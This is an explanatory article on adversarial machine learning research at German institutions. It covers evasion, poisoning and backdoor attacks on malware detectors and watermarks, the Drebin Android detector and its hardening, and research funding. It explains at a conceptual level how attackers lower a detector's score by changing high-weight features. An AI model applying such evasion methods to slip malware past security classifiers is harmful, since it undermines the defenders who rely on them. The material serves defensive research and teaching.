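# Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Security Research at Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum

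## What does it mean to attack a learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learning systems fail under deliberate attack and how to build systems that withstand it. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through is attacking a learning system. So is someone who adds misleading samples to the data a virus scanner learns from. Security researchers in the German cities of Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum have worked on such attacks since the 2010s. Their targets include malware detectors, programs that identify programmers by their coding style, speech recognisers and deepfake detectors. They have also catalogued the mistakes that make such systems look better than they are. The work rests on a few ideas, most of which can be explained with a very simple model.

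### A detector with three features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for instance phone apps into malicious and harmless ones. A preliminary step extracts measurable properties of the app, called features, and writes them as a list of numbers, the feature vector x. The classifier receives only this vector as input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs fit the training data, examples whose correct class is known. Developers then measure the error rate on test data, which are examples not used in training. They usually assume that training data, test data and later inputs come from the same source and are statistically alike.

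The simplest useful kind is the linear classifier, which computes a score:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each feature xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, which training sets, and b is a constant. A positive score means "malicious", a negative one "harmless".

An invented detector has three yes-or-no features: whether an app can send text messages (weight 1.5), whether it reads the phone's serial number (weight 1.0), and whether it has a settings screen (weight −1.2, because harmless apps in the training data had one more often). The constant is −2.0. A malicious app that sends texts and reads the serial number, but has no settings screen, has the vector (1, 1, 0) and the score 1.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 0.5, so the detector flags it. If its author adds a settings screen, the vector becomes (1, 1, 1), the score drops to −0.7, and the app passes as harmless although it does the same damage. Geometrically,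 the attacker has moved a point across the decision boundary, the set of points where f(x) = 0.

The attacker used the weights to choose what to change. The gradient of a function is the direction in which its value changes fastest, and for a linear classifier the gradient is w. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes early attacks on spam filters that worked this way. The attacker changed the words with the largest weights first, so that few changes were enough and the message stayed readable. One possible defence is to spread the weights more evenly. If the settings screen had a weight of only −0.4, the altered app would still score 0.1, and its author would have to find something else to change.

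The gradient of a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, differs from point to point, but an attacker can recompute it after every small step. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) did this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, and easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Adding the settings screen was an evasion attack, in which an attacker alters an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

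Poisoning happens earlier, while the system is learning. Suppose the developers retrain their detector every month on apps that outsiders submit. An attacker who submits many harmless apps that send text messages may lower that feature's weight, say from 1.5 to 0.9. The original malicious app, unchanged, then scores −0.1 and passes. Attackers can also use poisoning to make a system useless. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker who sends spam full of ordinary words, so that a spam filter that learns from it puts legitimate mail in the spam folder.

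A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST. The attack's inventors added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. An attacker using this method must control both some of the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the backdoor because test images do not contain the patch.

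### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Whether any of these attacks is dangerous depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The malware author in the example wants one app to pass, knows all the weights, and can add to the app but cannot remove the text messages that earn the money. The attack would be different if any of these assumptions did not hold.

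The assumption researchers vary most is how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query it by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible vectors, so a black-box attacker could try them all. Real detectors have far too many features for that, so the difficulty of an attack is measured by the number of queries it needs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data and attack it with full knowledge, and the result often fools the real target too.

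Biggio and Roli object to the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing. The attacker must at least know what sort of features the detector uses, because adding code that never runs will not affect a detector that watches programs while they run. Researchers use white-box attacks to measure the worst case, though they dispute how often real criminals come near it.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The field insists on testing against such attackers because a defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested their own PDF malware detector and found that their most aggressive evasion worked for only 0.025 per cent of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinear model was inherently robust. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers but was a poor fit for the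 model being tested. Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote the paper by Biggio and colleagues that introduced a gradient attack the same year, and they later used that attack to evade nonlinear PDF detectors. Vassilev and colleagues describe a later study that broke 13 published defences with tailored attacks, and they still consider it an open problem to build models that resist evasion without losing accuracy.

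The vector (1, 1, 1) in the malware example is not an app. The classifier computes in feature space, the space of numerical vectors, but the attacker has to deliver a program or document, which belongs to problem space. Changing a 0 to a 1 in the vector is trivial, but making the same change in problem space means adding a settings screen to the app, which must still install, run and do its harm. The new screen's code may also switch on other features, which have their own weights. Quiring (2021), in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, a doctoral thesis from Braunschweig, stresses that the two spaces have no one-to-one relation in most applications, so an attack computed on vectors does not directly yield a working file. For PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues treated removing content as infeasible and allowed the attacker only to add to a file. Researchers have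 since formalized the requirement that a modified program or document must still work.

### Two routes to the same discovery

Security researchers adopted machine learning to detect attackers, who then changed their behaviour to avoid detection. For example, once filters had learned to recognise words typical of spam, spammers misspelled those words and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the text into attached images. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, so spammers added noise to the images, much like the noise in CAPTCHAs. In such a setting, the assumption that future inputs will resemble the training data is false, because the opponent changes the inputs on purpose. Papers on how to trick linear spam filters, and on how to retrain the filters in response, appeared as early as 2004.

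Machine-learning researchers came to these attacks with a different goal. Christian Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what neural networks for image recognition had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected objects or backgrounds to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. This account comes from Biggio and Roli, who have their own claim to priority to defend, but Vassilev and colleagues also credit both groups with finding the gradient method independently in 2013.

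The two starting points led to different measurements. To study how unstable a network is, it is natural to measure the smallest change that fools it. An attacker has reason to go further. A malicious app with a score of −0.01 gets through, but the defender can catch it by moving the threshold slightly, while an app with a score of −0.7 is much harder to catch this way. Biggio and colleagues therefore limited how much the attacker could change and looked for the most confident mistake within that limit. Repeating this with larger and larger limits shows how quickly a detector fails as the attacker changes more. Keeping changes invisible is important for pictures but hardly matters for malware, because nobody looks at the file and it only has to work.

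### The same attack on a watermark

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a rights holder hides in an image or recording so that a detector can later identify the file. Pirates want to remove the pattern without spoiling the file. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018), from the Technical University of Braunschweig, showed that pirates and malware authors are solving the same problem, and that two research communities had worked on it in parallel without noticing.

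Watermark detection most clearly resembles classification in the simplest watermarking scheme, which the preprint *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes. The image is a vector x of pixel values, and the watermark is a vector w of random numbers. The owner publishes x̃ = x + w. The detector computes the weighted sum x̃·w and reports a watermark if the sum exceeds a threshold η. This rule can be rewritten as x̃·w − η > 0, which is the linear classifier with b = −η. Training derives a classifier's weights from data, whereas the owner of a watermark chooses w and keeps it secret.

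Attacks on learning systems also correspond to attacks on watermarks. Evasion means finding the smallest change t for which f(x + t) gives the class that the attacker wants. In watermarking, an "oracle attack" means finding the smallest t for which the detector no longer detects the watermark in x̃ + t. Similarly, model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its outputs for queries, corresponds to watermark estimation, in which an attacker reconstructs the hidden pattern and can then forge the watermark onto other files.

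Quiring and colleagues tested the correspondence in three experiments. In the first, they applied an attack from machine learning to Broken Arrows, a watermarking scheme built for a public code-breaking contest. They trained a neural network to tell marked from unmarked images as a substitute for the detector, then used the network's gradient to alter each image until the mark was gone. The attack succeeded on all 250 test images, with image quality comparable to results from the contest, although attacks that experts had tailored to Broken Arrows damaged the images less. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had 40,000 small greyscale training images, half of them marked with the same secret key, and knew which frequencies held the mark. *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking* (Quiring and Rieck, 2018) developed the attack further.

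The Braunschweig researchers then applied a defence from machine learning to watermarking. Oracle attacks probe a detector with distorted images that no honest user would submit. Biggio and others had already proposed classifiers that also check whether an input looks normal. The researchers added such a check to a watermark detector, which answered at random whenever an image failed it. Without the check, a standard oracle attack removed the watermark from all 50 test images. With a suitable setting, the attack removed none, and the check wrongly rejected no harmless image variations, a false-positive rate of zero. However, the attack was not adaptive, meaning that it was not designed to keep its queries looking normal.

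The third experiment applied a defence from watermark detectors to a learning system, and this time the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. The target was a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to the features and ends in one of several "leaves", each with its own answer. A known extraction attack recovers the leaves one by one by searching for the boundaries between them, which requires many queries close to those boundaries. The defence counts such queries and blocks the user when their share grows too large. Honest users stayed below the limit on all five data sets. The adaptive attacker hid each real query among 40 harmless-looking cover queries, which were either random or taken from leaked training data. The table gives the share of leaves that the attacker recovered.

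| Data set | Average number of leaves | No defence | Defence | Defence, random cover | Defence, cover from 10% of training data | Defence, cover from 50% of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 100% | 9% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 100% | 20% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| College | 18.8 | 100% | 10% | 8% | 29% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 100% | 20% | 48% | 46% | 100% |
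| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 100% | 11% | 11% | 43% | 100% |

Quiring and colleagues conclude that the defence effectively obstructs extraction. This holds for an attacker who knows nothing about the training data and targets a tree that is not very small. Random cover queries were enough to extract the smallest tree, and an attacker with half the training data recovered every tree in full. The defence reliably increases the number of queries an attacker needs. On the Orange Juice data, the attack with random cover made 86,354 queries and recovered half the tree, while the original attack needed 4,804 to recover all of it.

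Machine learning researchers can also learn from defences that failed in watermarking. Several groups had proposed protecting classifiers by adding randomness to their decisions. Watermarking researchers had tried this years earlier, found that an attacker can work around it, and moved on to monitoring the sequence of queries. According to Quiring and colleagues, nobody had yet examined that approach for learning systems. The contest around the Broken Arrows watermarking scheme was another useful precedent, because it increased the attacker's knowledge in stages. As *Fraternal Twins* describes it, participants started with three marked images and 30 detector queries a day. The organisers then lifted the daily limit, and finally published the scheme along with 10,000 images that carried the same mark.

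Even in that last stage the pattern w stayed secret, and the parallel with classifiers ends there. White-box attacks are the standard worst case for a classifier, but they make no sense for a watermark, since anyone who knows w can subtract it. Poisoning has no counterpart either, because the owner does not learn the pattern from data that an outsider could tamper with. Some watermark defences draw an entirely new decision boundary, which the owner is free to do. These defences do not carry over to classifiers, because a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data.

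## Which groups do this research, and who funds them?

Public money pays for most of this research. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of basic research, supported the Braunschweig work on classifiers and watermarks from 2018 to 2022 through the TWINS project. Konrad Rieck, a professor of computer science, led the group that did this work. The group began in Göttingen, moved to Braunschweig and is now in Berlin. The other centre is Bochum, where a university institute, a Max Planck institute and a large research cluster study computer security as a whole. Machine learning is a small part of their work.

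### Rieck's group: Göttingen, Braunschweig, Berlin

The group builds learning systems that detect attacks and find security flaws, and according to TU Berlin it also attacks learning systems and develops defences for them. Its early work was on detection. TU Berlin's *Research Projects* lists five projects from Göttingen, begun between 2011 and 2015, that all aimed to detect attacks or find flaws in software. The group turned to attacks on learning systems later, in Braunschweig, with the TWINS project. ELSA followed in 2019 and examined how to explain the decisions of neural networks in security. ALISON, which began in Berlin in 2023, concerns attacks in problem space, which involve real programs or documents.

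The Federal Ministry of Education and Research paid for nine of the 18 listed projects that began between 2011 and 2023. All nine had at least one company as a partner, such as Siemens, Zalando or SAP, and most aimed to develop practical methods for detecting malware, online fraud, propaganda and the like. The DFG paid for six projects, including TWINS, ELSA and ALISON, and the European Research Council (ERC), Google and Siemens each paid for one. Research on the weaknesses of learning systems has thus depended mainly on funders of basic research. AIGENCY, a ministry project that began in 2023, is a partial exception because it treats generative AI both as a security tool and as a threat.

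Rieck moved to TU Berlin on 1 January 2023 to head a new machine learning and security group within BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. In BIFOLD's *Welcome Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* (2023), he said he chose Berlin because the institute was bringing all the key areas of AI together. He is now also BIFOLD's deputy director.

TU Berlin lists three current projects. The ERC is funding MALFOY (2023–2027). The DFG is funding DISTEL (2026–2029), which compares how language models behave on different software and hardware. BIFOLD will fund AMIRA (2027–2030), which studies whether attackers can fake explanations of a model's inner workings. The group is working on AMIRA with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and Imperial College London, and was advertising a doctoral position for it in November 2026.

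### MALFOY: machine learning as the attacker's tool

MALFOY ("Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security") examines how attackers could use machine learning, whereas projects such as TWINS and ALISON study attacks on learning systems. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, MALFOY's guiding question is "how would a hacker use machine learning?"

Rieck won his ERC Consolidator Grant while still in Braunschweig. TU Braunschweig's *Prof. Konrad Rieck receives ERC Consolidator Grant* (2022) gives the amount as almost €2 million over five years. This is about average for the round, in which the ERC awarded €632 million to 313 projects.

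BIFOLD describes the project's basic method as a feedback loop between a learning algorithm and existing hacking tools, such as programs that search software for weak spots. The algorithm makes a suggestion, the tool tries it, and the result guides the next suggestion. The researchers then design defences, assuming that attackers will have such a system.

The work follows the stages of an attack. CORDIS's *Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security* describes the results up to June 2025:

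- **Reconnaissance.** The researchers examined the email settings of 12 million internet domains. The setting in question, the Sender Policy Framework, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its email. They found security gaps in about 150,000 domains and notified the operators.
- **Finding vulnerabilities.** One of three papers demonstrated flaws in earlier research on learned vulnerability detectors. Another compared learned and traditional ways of choosing which parts of a program to test.
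- **Preparing exploits.** An exploit is a method of turning a vulnerability into a break-in. Initial experiments on program memory did not produce the expected results, so the team turned to analysing compiled programs and to identifying the authors of malicious code.
- **Constructing attacks.** With colleagues at TU Braunschweig, the group developed the first fully automated way to generate a kind of attack text that works in many different parts of a web page. Its members also showed that manipulated PDF files can mislead the software that assigns conference papers to reviewers.

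These results only partly answer the guiding question. The email study surveyed existing weaknesses. The attack on reviewer assignment is adversarial machine learning in the usual sense, because its target is a learned system. Two of the group's 2026 papers, both listed by TU Berlin, come closer to the original idea. One is about personalised phishing with large language models, and the other is about using such models to change the form of malicious code.

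### How Bochum became a centre for security research

Security research in Bochum grew out of a private gift. In 2000 the entrepreneur Horst Görtz promised Ruhr University Bochum a donation if it created a degree programme in IT security. HGI's *25 Years of ITS* reports that the programme started with 30 students and now has more than 800.

Christof Paar and Hans Dobbertin used the donation to found the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security (HGI). It opened in 2002 in response to what HGI calls Europe-wide deficits in public research on IT security. About 160 scientists now work there. Dobbertin was a cryptographer, and Paar works on embedded security, the protection of small computers inside products such as cars and chip cards. HGI lists their chairs as its first two, and both fields are still prominent in Bochum.

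The Max Planck Society, which runs publicly funded institutes for basic research, founded a second institute in the city in May 2019. According to the Society's *Two elite researchers for IT security and data protection* (2019), the federal and state governments agreed to support it jointly. It was originally called the Max Planck Institute for Cyber Security and Privacy and is now the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Paar became a founding director with Gilles Barthe, a mathematician who develops methods for automatically checking that programs handle sensitive information correctly.

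The Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy's *Institute Mission* includes research in social science, economics and law as well as technology. In 2019 the founders wanted to know, for example, how privacy could survive AI's ability to analyse huge amounts of data, and how political opinion changes when algorithms select the news people see. They planned six departments and 12 research groups. The institute now has six directors. The Max Planck Society lists them under six fields, such as embedded security, system security and cryptographic engineering, and none of the six has machine learning in its name.

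### CASA and its money

The university and the Max Planck institute work together in CASA, a Cluster of Excellence. Such clusters are large research programmes with funding for a fixed period. German universities compete for them, and the DFG announces the winners. The HGI first thought of applying in early 2016, and CASA started in January 2019. The table compares its two funding periods.

| | First period | Second period |
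|---|---|---|
| Years | 2019–2025 | 2026–2032 |
| Title | Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries | Securing the Digital Society |
| DFG funding | €30 million | about €53 million |
| Subjects of the research hubs | Future cryptography; embedded security; secure systems; usability | Cryptography for the age of quantum computers; secure hardware; trustworthy systems; blockchains and other decentralised systems; the human side of security and privacy; trust in new technologies such as generative AI |

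HGI's *5 Years of Excellence* gives the budget for the first period, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Ceremonial launch of the new funding phase* gives the budget for the second. Both periods last seven years, so annual funding has risen from about €4.3 million to about €7.6 million.

Ruhr University Bochum holds the grant, and the HGI hosts the cluster. The DFG funds the project, and its project record, *EXC 2092*, lists the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, TU Berlin, the University of Bonn and the University of Duisburg-Essen as partners. TU Braunschweig is no longer involved as an institution. Companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon also collaborate with the cluster, mainly to put its results into practice.

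Eike Kiltz, a cryptographer, is the cluster's speaker. CASA's *Excellence Strategy* names Paar, Ghassan Karame and Angela Sasse as the hub leaders who run the cluster with him. According to CASA, three boards share the administration. The Management Board evaluates all of the cluster's activities, including the research programme. The early-career researchers' board has its own budget and decides on all spending by the graduate school. The third board coordinates work on equal opportunities and diversity. An Advisory Board of eight scientists from other countries and institutions helps assess the research and advises on strategy.

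### The place of machine learning in CASA

In the first period, machine learning belonged mainly to Hub C, "Secure Systems". Of the hub's three "research challenges", the one on machine learning was number 9, "Intelligent Security Systems". According to a comic book that CASA published for the general public, the researchers wanted to build systems that detect new threats with little human help, give correct results even under attack, and explain their decisions.

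Only part of that challenge concerned adversarial machine learning. Wendy Grossman, writing for CASA, says the main part was using machine learning to solve security problems, such as finding vulnerable code or fake images. Rieck led the additional work on making machine learning itself secure. Thorsten Holz, who spoke for Hub C, told Grossman that learning algorithms are "rather brittle", citing attacks on speech recognisers as an example.

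AI is more prominent in the second period, but more often as a danger to society than as a system under attack. The priorities in CASA's announcement include quantum technology, ransomware, and AI-based disinformation. Of the six new hubs, *Research Hub 6* deals most directly with AI. Its researchers develop safeguards against the misuse of generative AI and work on AI systems that are secure by design. *Research Hub 4* includes federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, but focuses mainly on blockchains and similar technology. DISTEL, Rieck's project on language models, is also part of the cluster.

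The CASA cluster's team list gives a rough idea of how many members work in each field. It names 40 people and briefly describes the main focus of 38. Twelve descriptions mention cryptography, at least as many mention the security of software, hardware or networks, and eight mention machine learning or AI. Some of these eight also mention the other topics. The DFG lists 25 researchers, including six of the eight people whose descriptions mention machine learning or AI, which is a similar proportion.

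Even eight is too high a count of those who study attacks on learning systems. Asja Fischer develops and analyses deep learning methods in general. Nils Jansen works on safe decision-making by AI, Bilal Zafar on fairness and explainability among other things, and Meeyoung Cha on language models and the reliability of information. Veelasha Moonsamy applies machine learning to security problems. Only Karame uses the term "machine learning security" for a research focus, while Rieck and Holz describe theirs as the combination of machine learning and security.

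CASA is probably not the largest source of money for Rieck's group. MALFOY, a European grant, brings the group about €400,000 a year. CASA's total budget is far larger, but if the cluster divided its second budget equally among the 25 researchers in the DFG's record, each would receive about €300,000 a year. The real division is unlikely to be equal, so this comparison is rough.

### Shared projects and people

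The CASA cluster links Rieck's group to Bochum, and did so before the group moved from Braunschweig to Berlin. In Braunschweig, the DFG funded the group's ELSA project as part of the cluster. PACO, on security flaws that arise when two programs read the same file differently, followed in 2020. TELLY, which tests the limits of machine learning in finding vulnerabilities, began in 2023, and DISTEL began in 2026. The group has had at least one CASA project in every year since the cluster began. Rieck is the only person from TU Berlin on the team list, so the university currently takes part in CASA only through his group.

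Much of the Braunschweig research took place within the cluster. CASA's page *Konrad Rieck* lists 22 papers, including work on code authorship, image preprocessing, deepfake detectors and explanation methods. In the first period Rieck belonged to the hubs for cryptography and embedded security as well as to Hub C, and some of the papers have little to do with machine learning, such as one about sending data to a computer that has no network connection.

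Researchers at different institutions also write papers together. Holz and Rieck wrote the paper on reviewer assignment with Thorsten Eisenhofer, Erwin Quiring and two others, according to the list in BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck*. Quiring had earned his doctorate in Braunschweig. Daniel Arp and Christian Wressnegger worked with Rieck on a paper about explanation methods and another about common mistakes in security research. Researchers from KIT and three colleges of the University of London also worked on the paper about common mistakes.

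Holz joined Ruhr University Bochum in 2010 and was co-speaker of CASA from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he moved to CISPA, a national research centre for information security in Saarbrücken, a move he discusses with Theobald in *I chose science* (2022). He has since returned to Bochum and, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Holz*, is now a director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Machine learning is only one of his subjects. CASA's *Thorsten Holz* includes a paper on protecting speech recognisers from adversarial examples, but also several on automated software testing and on defences built into programs.

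Fischer is professor of machine learning at Ruhr University. She took her doctorate in Copenhagen and worked in Montréal and Bonn before coming to Bochum. CASA's *Secure Systems* lists her as an investigator in Hub C during the cluster's first period, and she remains a member of the cluster in the second.

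## How does Drebin detect Android malware, and why is it so often attacked?

Drebin detects malicious Android apps. Konrad Rieck's group built it in Göttingen, with a colleague from Siemens. It works like the invented detector with three features, but uses about 545,000. For more than a decade, researchers have attacked it, hardened it and compared newer detectors with it.

### From an app to a score

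In *Drebin* (2014), Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues set out to check apps on the phone itself. Monitoring apps while they run would have slowed the phone too much, so Drebin uses static analysis, inspecting an app's files without running them. It reads the compiled code and the manifest, a file in which every app declares what it needs. It collects eight sets of text strings from these sources. Several of the sets concern API calls, the app's calls to Android system functions.

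| Source | Feature set | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | An app with GPS and network access could send out the user's location |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | Much malware asks for permission to send text messages |
| Manifest | App components | Variants of the same malware often share the names of their components |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | Malware may wait for the system message that the phone has restarted |
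| Code | Restricted API calls | Calling a protected function without asking for permission suggests a break-in |
| Code | Used permissions | Which of the requested permissions the code really uses |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | Reading the device number, sending texts, running external commands |
| Code | Network addresses | Servers that send commands or receive stolen data |

Each distinct string is one yes-or-no feature. Any single app lacks almost all of these features, so Drebin stores only the ones that are present.

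The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), whose training algorithm looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Since every feature is 0 or 1, the score is simply the sum of the weights of the features that the app contains:

f(x) = Σ wₛ, over all features s in app x

Drebin reports malware if the score exceeds a threshold. Training takes place on a separate computer, so the phone only has to download a model of about 280 kilobytes and add up weights.

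Drebin also uses the sum to explain its decision. It picks out the features that added most to the score and puts them into ready-made sentences, for example that the app uses the camera. The largest weights often match what is known about a malware family. FakeInstaller hides in copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages. Its top features are a call for sending texts (weight 1.12), the permission to send them (0.84) and the phone hardware (0.57). For GoldDream, which steals data, the second-largest weight (0.93) is for the address of one server. This helps an analyst, but the malware's author could move to another server.

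### The results of 2014

Arp and colleagues collected 131,611 apps between August 2010 and October 2012, almost three-quarters of them from Google's app store. They looked up the verdicts of ten antivirus scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, and counted an app as malware if at least two of the ten flagged it. Removing adware left 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. They trained Drebin on a random two-thirds of these, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

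Drebin detected 94 per cent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Three earlier static methods detected between 10 and 50 per cent at the same rate. Nine of the ten scanners detected less malware than Drebin, but their false-positive rates were at most 0.3 per cent. The average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so a rate of 1 per cent meant about two false alarms for every five phones. Arp and colleagues considered this acceptable.

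Drebin took 10 seconds on average to analyze an app on mobile devices and 0.75 seconds on a desktop computer. At the desktop speed, it could scan 100,000 apps in a day.

Drebin was much worse at detecting malware families that were missing from its training data. Adding just ten samples of a family to that data raised the average detection rate by more than 25 per cent. One family, Gappusin, remained hard to detect even with full training data. It mainly downloads other malware and has few suspicious features of its own.

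### A convenient target

The group published the malicious apps and the extracted features, so other researchers didn't have to collect malware themselves. The model is quick to retrain, and its weights are readable, so a researcher can see exactly why an attack succeeds, which is much harder with a neural network. *DRMD* (2025), which presents a newer detector, calls Drebin a foundational benchmark because of its simplicity. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of automated evasion, still uses Drebin's linear SVM as one of its seven targets and Drebin's features as one of its three feature spaces.

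As a result, "Drebin" can now mean the apps from 2010–2012, the eight feature sets or the linear classifier. Many papers keep one of these and replace the others.

### Limiting the largest weights

Arp and colleagues warned that malware authors might lower an app's score by adding harmless features, but they did not test this. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested it. Most of the team worked at the University of Cagliari, but it also included Arp and Rieck. In the strongest white-box attack, the attacker starts with the features with the largest weights, adding those that count as harmless and removing those that count as malicious. The attacker cannot remove anything from the manifest, because the app needs it to work. After two changes per app, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60 per cent, again at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

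The reason lies in how the SVM sets its weights. Training solves this problem:

minimise over w and b: ½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The label yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps. The sum penalises training apps that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small overall, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The formula still allows a few features to receive very large weights, and the largest in Drebin reached about 2.5. If a malicious app exceeds the threshold by 3.8, for example, changing two features with weights of about that size is enough to hide it.

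Suppose an attacker changes K features and turns x into x′. With the weights sorted by size, starting from the largest, the average effect of a change has an upper limit:

[f(x) − f(x′)] / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ max |wⱼ|

No change can lower the score by more than the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues therefore kept the SVM's training problem and added one condition, a lower and an upper bound on every weight:

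wₖ(lower) ≤ wₖ ≤ wₖ(upper), for every feature k

They called the result Sec-SVM. They chose the bounds by trying several values and looking for a good compromise between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under simulated attack. The largest weight fell to 0.5, so hiding the app in the example would take at least eight changes.

In the experiments, the attacker needed 15 changes instead of two to lower the detection rate to 60 per cent. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though 15 is only seven and a half times two. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the original. Its other drawback is that it must spread its decision over many features, some of them redundant, whereas an ordinary SVM can ignore most of them.

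Bounding the weights also changed which alterations worked best for the attacker. Against the ordinary SVM, the attacker mostly added features that are rare in malware, such as a permission requested by only 0.05 per cent of malicious apps. Removing common features, such as a system call found in 93 per cent of the malicious apps, was more effective against Sec-SVM. Removal is riskier for the attacker because a careless deletion can make the app crash. *More Is Never Less* (2026) counters additions more directly with a monotone model, in which adding something to an app can never make it look more harmless.

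Sec-SVM cannot help once an attacker has changed so many features that the malware's vector looks like that of a harmless app. No classifier can then tell the two apart without better features. The experiment also altered feature vectors rather than actual apps. Having to make fifteen changes is a serious obstacle only if each is hard to make in a working program, which researchers later examined by attacking whole apps.

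### Old apps and duplicates

The Drebin collection ends in 2012 and covers 179 malware families. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the datasets that are too old or too narrow for studying how malware changes, and introduces a collection with 1,380 families. Researchers still use Drebin for that purpose. For example, *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) uses eight of Drebin's larger families.

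Duplicates are a less visible problem. Arp and colleagues say that Drebin learns quickly from ten samples because members of a malware family are often the same repackaged app with slight changes. A random split puts such near-copies into both the training and the test data. Part of the 94 per cent therefore probably comes from recognising near-copies of training apps, which would also fit Drebin's weak results on families missing from the training data.

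Overlap also affects later experiments. Demontis and colleagues tested their detectors on malware from a second source, partly to see how well they handled unfamiliar samples, but note that some of these samples were also in the Drebin data. *ADAPT* (2025) reports duplicates in two widely used newer collections, with apps from 2012–2018 and 2019–2021, and uses cleaned versions because duplicates can affect the results.

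A random split also lets a detector train on apps that are newer than those in the test. *TESSERACT* (2024), a framework for testing malware detectors, treats unrealistic timing and unrealistic shares of malware as biases that hide a detector's real performance. A detector may also learn to recognise the app store an app came from instead of the malware.

### Drebin's features on recent apps

Malware and harmless apps both change over time, so a detector's training becomes outdated, a problem called concept drift. Haque and colleagues measured it on about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, using Drebin's features. They trained models on apps from 2013 and 2014 and did not update them afterwards. They mainly measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct; 100 is perfect. A linear SVM scored 95.0 on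 apps from the training period, 52.9 on apps from 2016–2017 and 41.9 on apps from 2018–2025. It missed 5 per cent of the malware in the first period and 70 per cent in the last. False alarms did not increase, so a user would have had no sign that the detector was failing.

Regular updates should help, and several comparisons simulate them. Each month, analysts label the few hundred apps that the detector classifies with the least certainty, and the detector is retrained with them. The table compares F1 scores for linear SVMs, neural networks and models built from decision trees.

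| Apps from | New labels per month | Linear SVM | Best neural network | Best tree-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 400 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| 2019–2021 | 400 | 74.1 | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| 2021–2024 | 400 | 30.4 | 43.5 | 37.8 |
| 2018–2025, after training on 2013–2014 | none | 41.9 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

The figures for 2012–2018 and 2019–2021 come from *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025), which added tree-based models to an earlier comparison. Those for 2021–2024 come from *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025), and the last row is from Haque and colleagues. Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the collections use different definitions of malware and contain different shares of it.

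The linear SVM comes last in each row. The advantage of neural networks over tree-based models is less clear. With fewer than 400 new labels a month, the tree-based model CatBoost beat the best neural network on the 2019–2021 apps too. On another large collection, Liu and colleagues list 97 per cent accuracy for both Drebin and DetectBERT, a neural network that analyses the app's code, while CatBoost reached 98 per cent. That test did not separate older apps from newer ones.

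The low scores for 2021–2024 come from Hypercube, a collection that *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) introduced to avoid the known biases. All its apps come from Google's store and are dated by publication, and one in ten is malware. Herzog and colleagues tested ten detectors on it over 30 months, and all of them got worse despite monthly updates. The original Drebin lost about 1.3 points of F1 a month. Sec-SVM had the lowest average score, 26.8, and declined fastest, by 1.6 points a month. Its loss of accuracy, which Demontis and colleagues found to be slight on apps from 2010–2012, is thus larger on recent apps.

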